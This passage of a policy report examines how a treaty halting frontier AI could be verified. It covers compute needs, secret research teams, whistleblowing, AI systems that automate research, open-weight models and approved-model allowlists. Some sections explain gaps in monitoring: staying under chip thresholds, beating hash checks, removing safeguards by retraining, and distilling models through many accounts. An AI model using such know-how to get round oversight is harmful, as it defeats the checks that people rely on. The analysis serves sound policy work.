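The evidence is stronger for total computation than for hardware. Of the 36 innovations, 18 took less than 10^21 FLOP, which eight H100s running at 40% of their theoretical speed could perform in under four days. But the papers give the hardware for only 23 innovations. Thirteen of these used less than eight H100-equivalents, and one more used almost exactly eight. The innovations without hardware data include eight of the ten that took the most computation, so their researchers probably had larger clusters. If all the innovations without hardware data used more than one eight-H100 server, only a little more than a third of the 36 would fit on one.

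A small cluster can make up for its size by running longer. The draft treaty lets anyone keep 16 H100s without monitoring, and in a year these could perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the published experiments used for 35 of the 36 innovations. Some would still have been out of reach, because researchers used more than eight H100-equivalents at once for at least nine of them. Seven of those nine were ways to spread training over many chips, which nobody can test properly on a few.

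Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, the earlier research that each innovation built on, later tests at a larger scale, and the methods that companies keep secret. The research therefore took more compute than the totals show. But most of these researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to save it, so a group with 16 chips might manage with less than they used.

The compute used to develop each algorithmic innovation has also grown, by about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. A hidden group would then need far more chips than the draft treaty allows outside monitored sites. However, part of this growth may have occurred only because researchers had larger budgets.

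### Proving an idea at scale

A group that has enough hardware to test an idea may still be unable to tell whether it is a good one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed one improvement at a time from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. Most improvements cut the compute by less than half, and all of them together cut it by less than a factor of 10. Yet an earlier estimate of the total gain from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023 was a factor of 22,000.

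To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and an older design, the LSTM, at several sizes. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. If this trend continues, the factor grows to about 350 at around 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of compute for notable models in 2023. The Chinchilla scaling laws also helped larger models more than smaller ones. Together, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and the Chinchilla scaling laws account for 88% of the improvement the team could explain, counted in doublings.

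The team concludes that researchers without much compute may overlook important ideas, because the benefits look modest in small tests. Some good algorithms might even make a small model worse. Limits on compute would therefore slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use. This conclusion is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million weights. The team also left out reinforcement learning, which has become an important part of training.

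The Transformer shows that an idea can help most at large scale and still take little compute to find. By Barnett's count, its inventors used eight old chips that together had less than a tenth of the computing power of one H100. Its advantage was already visible in small models, though nobody could have measured the full benefit there. The Chinchilla scaling laws took more compute to find. An earlier team had worked out the wrong rule, partly because its models were too small, and the experiments behind the better rule would have kept 16 H100s busy for about six months.

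*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the measurements but suggests another reason for the pattern. Developers expected to have more compute every year, so they may have looked for algorithms that suit large models. Under a halt, a hidden group would look for algorithms that suit small models, and nobody knows how many such algorithms exist.

American export controls limited DeepSeek's access to chips, so it had reason to economise. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta needed 30.8 million hours on better chips for a model that performed no better. Some observers doubt DeepSeek's figure. Even if it is correct, DeepSeek used far more hardware than a hidden group would have. The same run would take 20 years on 16 chips, and three of the innovations that DeepSeek developed for its models took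 more than 10^23 FLOP each.

A hidden group could therefore make discoveries on hardware that inspectors are unlikely to find, but would often need a visible cluster to confirm and use those discoveries. To stop the work before then, inspectors have to look for the people doing it.

### How many people could do the work

The estimates of how many people inspectors would need to watch range from about a hundred to tens of millions.

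| Group | Estimated size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People one company's research head would trust with a very expensive training run | Fewer than 150 | Interview with David Luan of Amazon, 2025 |
| Researchers at leading AI companies | About 5,000 | 2,708 names in the credits of six models, rounded up for companies that publish none |
| People attending the main AI conferences | About 70,000 | Attendance estimates |
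| Staff of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Company headcounts |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | Users of a model-sharing site and students of an online course |

These figures come from Scher and colleagues, who think states could follow a significant share of the top researchers. The six lists of names may count some people twice and include others who contributed little to the algorithms. They also omit capable people who work elsewhere. Inspectors who watched only the AI companies would miss researchers at consulting firms, for example. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) used online career profiles to estimate that 403 of these firms employ about 1,100 highly technical machine-learning researchers, with an 80% confidence range of 252 to 3,165.

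Most of these people would presumably obey the law. Scher guesses that if governments made the research a crime, total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, partly because investors would leave too. He calls this figure speculative. A drop that large would leave the equivalent of 50 to 500 of the 5,000 company researchers. But those who continued would be the people most willing to take risks, and some might have a government's protection.

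### Whistleblowers and interviews

Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most promising ways to find secret projects. He models rewards for whistleblowers on a programme at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected as a result of their reports and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Judging by that programme, people will report their employers for money. But a government running a secret project would not fine itself, so other states would have to fund the rewards. Scher and colleagues add that a government may see such payments as bribing its citizens to defect.

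For someone inside a state project, safety may matter more than money. The draft treaty would void secrecy contracts that stop people from reporting violations, ban retaliation, and offer informants and their families asylum and safe transit. The asylum offer has precedents in US law. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists, including weapons experts.

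A project becomes more likely to leak as more people know about it. If each member had a 1% chance of reporting it in any year, a 100-person project would have a 63% chance of exposure within a year, and a ten-person project about 10%.

The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that 1% may be far too high. If it had 20,000 staff for the 12 years before Vladimir Pasechnik defected and revealed its scale, the rate was one such defection per 240,000 person-years. Many of the staff knew only a small part of the programme, and leaving the Soviet Union was hard. AI researchers who fear the technology they are building might be much more willing to talk. But at the Soviet rate, a team of 20 could expect to work for thousands of years without a leak.

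Inspectors could also question researchers. They would ask what each person has worked on since the halt began and check the answers against those of colleagues for contradictions. If two interviewers spent a day on each person twice a year, covering 5,000 researchers would require about 90 full-time interviewers. Covering everyone who attends the main conferences would require nearly 1,300.

The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, whose own governments could watch to prevent misconduct. Researchers would be very unlikely to reveal a state secret in front of their own government. In Syria, chemical weapons experts helped inspectors in 2025, after the government that had employed them fell.

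Scher would also support research into lie detectors. The CIA and the National Security Agency require all their staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that the tests work for screening. A test that wrongly flagged 5% of honest people would flag 250 out of 5,000 honest researchers, so a failed test could at most be a reason to ask more questions.

### Intelligence, warrants and publications

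Intelligence agencies could watch known researchers without their cooperation. They could intercept messages, trace payments and look for several specialists leaving their jobs without taking new ones. They could also run sting operations, in which an agent pretends to recruit for a secret project, or offers to rent chips to one, and sees who accepts. Police already use stings against drug dealers, terrorists and people trying to buy materials for weapons of mass destruction.

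Governments have also paid scientists to stay where others could see them. In 1994 the United States and its partners set up the International Science and Technology Center, which gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work to reduce the temptation to sell their skills. A similar fund for AI researchers who lost their jobs in a halt would make them less tempted to join a hidden project, and those who turned down the money might attract attention.

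Intelligence on secret weapons programmes has a mixed record. States gave nuclear inspectors documents and satellite images that helped them investigate undeclared work in Iran. But before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American and British agencies described weapons stockpiles that did not exist. A secret AI project would be harder to detect than a weapons programme, since its only signs might be a few payments and a rack of servers.

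Inspectors who suspected forbidden research would need to be able to search for it. Scher proposes international warrants for buildings, files and computers, perhaps from an international judge whom the host country has accepted in advance. The draft treaty's procedure is weaker because a challenge inspection needs a consensus of the Executive Council, which means either the United States or China could block a search of its own territory. If the council agreed, the accused state would have 24 hours to open the site. Officials could search people and vehicles leaving during that time, but the occupants could still erase their files.

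A state can also refuse an inspection. In 1993 nuclear inspectors demanded a special inspection in North Korea based on intelligence. North Korea turned them away and announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other governments learned from the refusal that North Korea had something to hide, though the inspectors did not find out what was at the site.

Publications are much easier to monitor. Nuclear inspectors routinely read scientific papers for signs of undeclared work, and AI systems could help scan new papers and public code for forbidden methods. This would catch people who oppose the halt on principle and publish to undermine it. It would also catch loose groups of academics who need to share results to make progress, although by then others may have copied the method.

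A secret state project would publish nothing, but a sudden lack of papers can itself be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that they were working on a bomb. This clue would be weaker under a halt, because thousands of AI researchers complying with it would also stop publishing.

### When AI systems do the research

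All of these methods depend on people who know about the project. If AI systems could do the research, a hidden project would need chips and the weights of a capable model, but few people who could reveal it. The halt would leave existing models in use, so the risk depends on how much of the research they can already do.

Most of the measurements come from the companies that build the models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes several tests, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent Anthropic figure. Chan's co-authors include OpenAI and Anthropic staff.

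| Measurement | Result | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic, with its own models as judges |
| Speeding up the code that trains a small model | 3-fold in May 2025, 52-fold in April 2026; a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold | Anthropic |
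| Choosing a better next step than a researcher who was about to take a detour | 51% of cases in November 2025, 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic, with its own model as judge |
| Length of the tasks, in human working time, that AI models can complete on their own | Doubles about every four months; earlier, every seven | METR, as reported by Anthropic |
| Paid trial of technical AI safety work | No AI model passed; five of eight consulting firms did | *How much technical talent is there?* |

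The 64% overstates the models' ability because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. When the researcher's choice was strong, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. Anthropic says its models still fall well short of people in deciding which problems to work on. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

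One of Anthropic's experiments resembles what a hidden project might do. The company had a group of AI agents research whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent a week on this and closed 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models, as Gundlach and colleagues would predict.

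A small hidden site could run fewer AI researchers than a large company. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI systems match human experts and cost the same to run as today's systems, one leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers. If a million H100-equivalents could run two million of them, 16 H100s could run about 32. Those 32 would be a strong team, but running them would leave no chips free for experiments.

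Automation would therefore probably make experiments the bottleneck, rather than researchers. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on this as mixed. If experiments must grow with the largest models, a small site will soon fall behind, however many AI researchers it runs. If researchers can predict large-scale results from small tests, as they already can in some cases, the site could keep making progress. Scher notes that it is not publicly known how far compute limits leading AI research.

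Inspectors would then have to watch AI systems as well as people. On monitored chips, inspectors could screen the models' work for forbidden research, or allow only approved models to run. Scher would also forbid the development of new models that are good at AI research, for instance by limiting code to 5% of their training data. He warns that no test can currently prove a model lacks an ability. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft treaty in 2025, they thought it was not obvious that existing models could advance the forbidden research much. Given Anthropic's figures, that no longer seems a safe assumption.

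### Earlier limits on research

Governments and scientists have tried to restrict research before, with very different results.

| Field | Restriction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Since 1946, American law has treated weapon-design data as secret from the moment anyone produces it | Protected many details for decades, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 |
| Cryptography | From 1954, the United States controlled the export of encryption as it did weapons | Failed; the government dropped most of the controls by 2000 |
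| Genetic engineering | Scientists paused some experiments in 1974 and agreed on safety rules in 1975 | Reduced the work, but Soviet scientists continued |
| Bird flu | Scientists paused some experiments in 2012, and the US government paused funding for similar work from 2014 to 2017 | The scientists' pause held for a year; laboratories could still work without federal money |

Censors could recognise nuclear secrets such as a bomb design or the exact critical mass of plutonium, and a spy who stole them still needed uranium or plutonium, which takes large, conspicuous plants to produce. Secrecy delayed other countries, and control of the materials made it hard for them to use what they learned. Controlling AI chips similarly makes it hard to use ideas that work only at large scale, but not ideas that work on one server.

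Cryptography resembles algorithm research because it consists of mathematics and of code that runs on ordinary computers. In 1976 two American researchers published a way for strangers to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, and others soon turned the idea into a practical system. By the early 1990s, a programmer had released strong encryption on the internet for free, and activists were printing algorithms on T-shirts. Banks and software companies also needed encryption, and export controls put American sellers at a disadvantage.

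The controls on cryptography also came from only one country and its allies, so people could get encryption software from elsewhere. A halt that both the United States and China enforced would leave fewer places to do forbidden research. But it would face the same commercial pressure, and anyone could still copy a published algorithm within minutes.

The voluntary pauses in biology worked best among scientists who shared the concern behind them. Many AI researchers do not believe their work is dangerous, so a halt could not rely on voluntary compliance in the same way.

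### The cost to free speech and lawful research

The draft treaty would forbid publishing or teaching prohibited research, as well as doing it. In the United States, this would raise free-speech objections under the constitution. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, sued after officials told him that he needed an arms-export licence to publish his encryption program, and in 1996 a federal court in California ruled that source code is speech. Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to teach foreign students about encryption, also sued, and in 2000 an appeals court held that the constitution protects code.

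These rulings may still allow some limits on publishing algorithms, but the US government would have to justify each one. The Supreme Court has never decided whether information can be legally secret from the moment someone thinks of it. It might have decided this after the government sued in 1979 to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case. China's government could impose such limits more easily, so the two countries might enforce the same treaty very differently.

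Lawful research would suffer even if the courts allowed the restrictions. Scher and colleagues exempt work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis, and their technical body would answer questions about unclear cases. But a researcher who faced prison for a wrong guess might abandon any project near the line. That line would be hard to draw. In the experiment by Anthropic's agents, for example, they worked on a safety problem by looking for better ways to train a model.

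Surveillance would affect many people who had done nothing wrong. Scher's list of possible measures includes monitoring software on researchers' work computers and secured offices where personal phones are forbidden. Inspectors would also track where former AI researchers work. A government could use the same powers to follow critics, silence an academic or search a business rival's computers while claiming to enforce the halt. Scher himself warns of political repression and excessive surveillance.

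The proposed penalties add to this danger. Scher and colleagues say the penalties may need to be severe, and suggest that states consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. A government could use such a charge to jail a scientist it found inconvenient.

Scher and colleagues reply that continuing AI development carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule, because one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligent system. This argument will persuade only readers who think such a system is likely soon. They also note that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research. These examples show that the powers are not new, but they don't show that governments have used them well.

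They propose narrow legal powers, oversight by several countries, and public reporting. Automated screening, which Scher also proposes for companies' code, would limit how much a person sees. These safeguards would work best where independent courts can stop a search or release a prisoner. Where courts answer to the government, foreign inspectors might be the only outsiders able to notice abuse, though their job would be to look for AI research.

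## Released model weights and copied code

A hidden project that wanted AI systems to do its research could use a publicly released model instead of stealing one. On 4 November 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of its best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The weights are on Hugging Face's website, and anyone with enough hardware can run them independently, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). If governments agreed on a halt, they could forbid further releases, but they could not find and delete every copy of this model.

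Training code is public too. Free programs for training large models have existed for years, and a public consortium in Switzerland has published the weights, data and training code of a national model, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026).

Released weights also let people skip the computation that a halt would forbid. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is nearly six times the upper limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The 16 H100s that the draft lets anyone keep unmonitored would need about 29 years to repeat that training run.

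### How long copying takes

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a file of one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. A 10-gigabit line, which is ordinary equipment in a data centre, carries 10^10 bits per second:

(8 × 10^12) ÷ 10^10 = 800 seconds

That is a little over 13 minutes, or perhaps 14 with the usual network overhead. The original stays where it was.

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights. They take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed to four bits, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

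| File | Size | 10-gigabit line | 1-gigabit line (fast home connection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large code repository | 100 MB | 0.08 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Model with a trillion weights, one byte each | 1 TB | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, compressed | 1.4 TB | 19 minutes | 3.1 hours |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 16 bits per weight | 5.6 TB | 75 minutes | 12.4 hours |

The compressed version fits on a portable drive but is harder to run. The weights alone would fill the memory of 18 H100s, slightly more than the draft treaty's limit of 16. However, that limit is based on computing speed, not memory. Nvidia's H200 calculates as fast as an H100 but has 141 GB of memory instead of 80, so 16 of them could hold the compressed model with memory left over. A small group could therefore run the strongest open-weight model without breaking the hardware rule.

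Weaker models need much less hardware. Meta says its Muse Spark Open runs on two of Apple's Mac Studio desktop computers, according to Anews' *Meta unveils new open AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026). No chip register would include those computers. But the models that fit on small machines are less capable. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a September report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. The best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leader on a widely used index, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. Mozilla said the largest models are open, but most of the people who hold them can't run them.

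### Open-weight models at the end of 2026

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the release date of each major open-weight model with that of the first public closed model to match its score. By this measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it was released on 1 December.

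Other measures give longer lags for the leading open-weight models. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026, and three months in an earlier edition of the same comparison. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well models can break into computer systems and found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was four to seven months behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports a similar result for the newer GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's own index of these skills.

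| Measure | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|
| Overall score, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Overall score, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Length of tasks completed (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Hacking skills, GLM-5.2 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months; earlier open models, 6 to 10 |
| Hacking skills, GLM-5.3 (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*) | About 7 months |

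The true lag is probably somewhat longer than the overall scores suggest, because companies may have stronger models that they haven't released. The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against comparing models from different years on one set of benchmarks, since each benchmark suits the models of its time.

If all developers stopped on the same day, the best public models would stay roughly three to six months behind the best closed ones. Good security at the closed companies could then protect only the abilities that public models still lacked.

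The most relevant ability for a hidden project is AI research. PostTrain Bench tests how well an AI agent can improve a small language model by training it. In the results that IT之家 published, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 36.5, and the best closed model listed scored 44.6. The comparison appears to be Moonshot's own, so it needs independent confirmation. If it is roughly right, a hidden group can already download a model that is not far behind the best closed one at this task, without having to steal the closed model's weights.

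Open-weight models are also very widely used. Hugging Face has 13 million users and 2.5 million public models, many of them modified versions of others. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. In August 2026, 60% of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* calls Chinese models the global default for developers who want downloadable weights.

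The OpenRouter figure comes from *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), which adds that it does not count people who run models on private machines. Some companies also build products on these models. Anysphere, for example, trained the coding model in its Cursor tool from Kimi K2.5. Governments that wanted to withdraw open-weight models would therefore face objections from many ordinary businesses as well as AI developers.

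### Leaks and imitation

Closed models and code have also become public by accident. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers only. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and within another week or so a programmer had the model running on a laptop. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but copies kept circulating.

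In January 2024 a compressed model from the French company Mistral appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer had leaked it. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published about half a million lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. People copied the code to public sites within hours, and rewritten versions stayed online after Anthropic asked for their removal. Neither leak required anyone to break into the company's systems.

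Someone without a model's weights can also imitate it by training another model on its answers, which is known as distillation. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University collected 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model for less than $500. They then spent less than $100 training the smallest LLaMA model on those examples, and the result followed simple instructions about as well as the OpenAI model. However, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that such copies picked up the original's style far better than its factual knowledge.

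Companies have since made much larger attempts, if the accusations are true. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, including Moonshot, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That July, within a week of Kimi K3's release, the White House stepped up its own accusations of distillation and hinted at sanctions, according to the Japanese site @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*.

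Imitation would be hard to stop under a halt that leaves existing models in service. At 1,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges come to 16 billion tokens. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion of its weights for each token, so training it on that much text would take about 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins under the draft treaty. Companies serving models could look for customers who send suspiciously many requests, but a patient imitator could spread requests over many accounts. Imitation threatens a halt less than a new algorithm would, because it would mostly spread abilities that already exist.

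### What inspectors can still check

Inspectors cannot confirm that no one has a copy of a published model, because even a search of every known data centre would miss a copy on a drive in a cupboard. They could still confirm several narrower claims.

| Claim | Can inspectors check it? |
|---|---|
| No copies of a published model remain | No |
| No developer publishes a new model | Mostly, but only after the release |
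| Hosting platforms don't offer forbidden models | Yes for exact copies, less reliably for altered ones |
| Nobody retrains a large model on declared chips | Partly, with the workload checks described earlier |
| Declared chips run approved models only | Not yet reliably |

New releases are the easiest to monitor. A model spreads only if people hear about it, so inspectors would usually hear about it too. They might even have time to stop the weights from being published. Moonshot, for example, offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service on 23 October and published the weights 12 days later, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. @IT reports that such delays have generally grown longer. But if someone published a forbidden model, inspectors could only investigate who was responsible. Developers can help them by giving each customer a slightly different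 copy, so that inspectors can trace a leaked file to its source.

Platforms such as Hugging Face could compare the hash of every uploaded file with a list of forbidden ones. Companies already use hashes to confirm that they have the right model, and DoorDash, an American delivery company, told Congress that it does so. But compressing a model or changing a single weight produces a new hash. Platforms would also need programs that compare the weights themselves, since a lightly modified model stays numerically close to the original. Even then, people could exchange files directly, so removing a model from the main platforms would make it harder for casual users to find but would hardly affect a determined group.

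Large-scale retraining is easier to catch because it needs far more memory than running a model. At the usual 16 bytes per weight, retraining all the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro would take about 45 terabytes of memory. That would require about 560 H100s, which the draft treaty would place in a monitored facility. But a developer can add a small set of new weights and train only those, using little more memory than the model needs to run. Small models can also be fully retrained with too few chips to fall under this rule. Alibaba offers a version of its Qwen 3.8 with 27 billion weights, and six H100s have enough memory to retrain all of it.

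A small amount of retraining can remove a model's safeguards. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the safeguards of open models are easy to bypass because nobody controls access to them. Developers can leave some abilities out before release. Moonshot says that removing cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro lowered its score on a difficult hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model still solved most of the problems, and others could train it on the missing data.

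### Export controls on software

Governments have more power over a model that stays on its developer's servers than over one whose weights have been released. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Nobody could switch off a published model for all its users, and American export rules generally don't cover software that is already public.

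In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 states coordinate their export controls, added "intrusion software", meaning certain hacking tools, to its control list. Scher considers this the closest precedent for an international control on a type of software. Security researchers protested that the wording also covered their work finding and fixing flaws, and the members narrowed it in 2017. China does not belong to the arrangement, so a halt would need a new agreement.

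Requiring a licence to publish weights would also face the constitutional objections that defeated some encryption controls. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections either way.

### Lists of approved models

Since inspectors can't recall a published model, they could try to keep it off the large clusters. Scher describes three possible rules for monitored chips. A blocklist would forbid certain models, an allowlist would permit only certain models, and a size limit would permit any model below a given number of weights. Scher thinks an allowlist makes more sense than a blocklist because no test can prove that a model is safe.

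An allowlist might work as follows:

1. A developer submits a model, and the verification authority tests it.
2. If the model passes, the authority adds a hash of its weights to a digitally signed list.
3. When an operator loads a model, software built into the chip calculates the hash of the weights and refuses to run them if it isn't on the list.
4. The chip signs a record of what it loaded, and inspectors compare this with the operator's own log.

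Developers can filter a model's training data, try to remove its knowledge of AI research, or train it to refuse such work. According to Scher, all of these methods still have serious weaknesses, and so do the tests used to check them.

The authority would also find it hard to decide whether to approve the strongest models. If it approved Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, large clusters could run it as a capable research assistant, and inspectors would have to screen the requests. If it refused, thousands of companies might lose a model they depend on.

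Modified versions would add a great deal of work because each has its own hash. If one test took a server a day, testing the 2.5 million models on Hugging Face would occupy nearly 7,000 servers for a year. Most of those models are small enough to exempt, but companies would keep making new versions of the large ones.

Enforcement on the chip is even harder. Chips and their software are proprietary, which Scher says makes it difficult to prove to outsiders which model a chip is running. A chip only multiplies numbers and has no built-in way to distinguish a model's weights from other numbers. Until better hardware exists, inspectors would have to rely on network taps and recomputation.

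Copy protection for films and music is the nearest precedent, and Scher says it has a poor record. Film studios encrypted DVDs and gave approved players the keys. Programmers broke the scheme in 1999, about three years after the first players went on sale, and anyone could then copy a disc. The owner of a player can study it in private for as long as they like, and one success is enough because an unprotected copy can spread to everyone. Scher cites a 2003 paper by four Microsoft researchers, *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, which argued that copy protection would fail for similar reasons.

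Approved-model lists would be easier to enforce than DVD copy protection in some ways. A verification authority could seal the machines in a few thousand data centres and return to check the seals, which film studios could not do with players in people's homes. Breaking the lock on one cluster would unlock only that cluster, unless the same method worked remotely on others. But the opponent might be a government with its own chip laboratories, which is far more capable than the hobbyists who broke DVD copy protection. Published weights also have no protection, so a list could not restrict anyone whose chips inspectors had not found.

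### The case for openness

Anyone can test an open-weight model without its developer's permission. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed GLM-5.2 and found that it was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when Z.ai released it, though well behind the strongest closed American models. Other researchers can also repeat a test on the same weights, whereas a company can change a hosted model at any time.

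Access to a model's weights lets researchers do things they can't do with its answers alone. The method for finding traces of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese models, for instance, depends on examining the weights. Researchers in Lausanne worked with the Red Cross to build an open medical model adapted to the organisation's humanitarian guidelines.

Open-weight models can also help defenders. During the attack by OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face tried to use closed models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used a GLM model instead. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* thinks the general argument that open weights help defenders is overstated, because attackers adapt faster than institutions such as hospitals.

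Another argument for open models is that if only a few companies or governments control the best models, everyone else depends on their decisions, as Anthropic's foreign customers found in June. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that open models make it harder for a government to cut people off from information and services. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute accepts that many safety concerns are sincere, but points out that closed companies could lose business to cheaper open rivals. A halt that banned open releases while OpenAI and Anthropic kept selling access would protect the two companies' business, even if that was not the halt's purpose.

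Published methods would help inspectors, who could read about a training method in a paper with a publication date, add it to the list of approved methods and recognise it in a company's code. Estimates of how much hardware it takes to discover an algorithm also rely on developers' descriptions of their work. But releases are often only partly open. Tech.eu reports that none of the 16 notable releases Mozilla examined included full information about the training data.

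Despite these benefits, releasing models makes a halt harder to verify, and new releases do so far more than old ones. Models that are already public can't be recalled, so letting people study and use them makes inspectors' work only slightly harder, provided large clusters remain under watch. A new release of a stronger model would permanently increase what a hidden group could do with 16 chips. Scher expects tighter secrecy about models and methods to delay forbidden projects at first, but to give no lasting assurance that they had stopped.

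The Manhattan Institute proposes that American companies release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations, in return for permission to cooperate on security. A stricter version for a halt could allow only releases no more capable than models already public. This would preserve competition and outside research while giving violators little they couldn't already download. It would still depend on evaluators noticing every important ability before release, including any that someone could add later with a little more training.

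## How better algorithms and distributed training lower the limits to be policed

A fixed limit in FLOP permits more capable models every year, because developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computation. By contrast, the amount of sarin that makes a dangerous weapon stays the same from year to year, so a treaty can set a threshold in grams without having to revise it. Limits on nuclear tests have the same advantage, including the 150-kiloton cap on underground tests that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to in 1974, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for their limits on training.

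Researchers measure algorithmic progress as the factor by which the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls each year. If the factor is 3, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today will take about 3.3 × 10^23 in a year and 1.1 × 10^23 a year later. The name is slightly misleading, because most measurements also count the gains from better training data.

### Three estimates of the speed

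The draft treaty assumes a factor of 3. This figure comes from Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which starts from a formula for a model's error in predicting text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the error, N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and E is the error that no model can avoid. The other letters are constants. Ho's team let each weight and each piece of data count for more in later years, and estimated the growth rate that best fitted models from 2012 to 2023. The estimate covers only pre-training.

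In December 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a factor of 6. They first used 1,324 test results to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

C = k ln F + b

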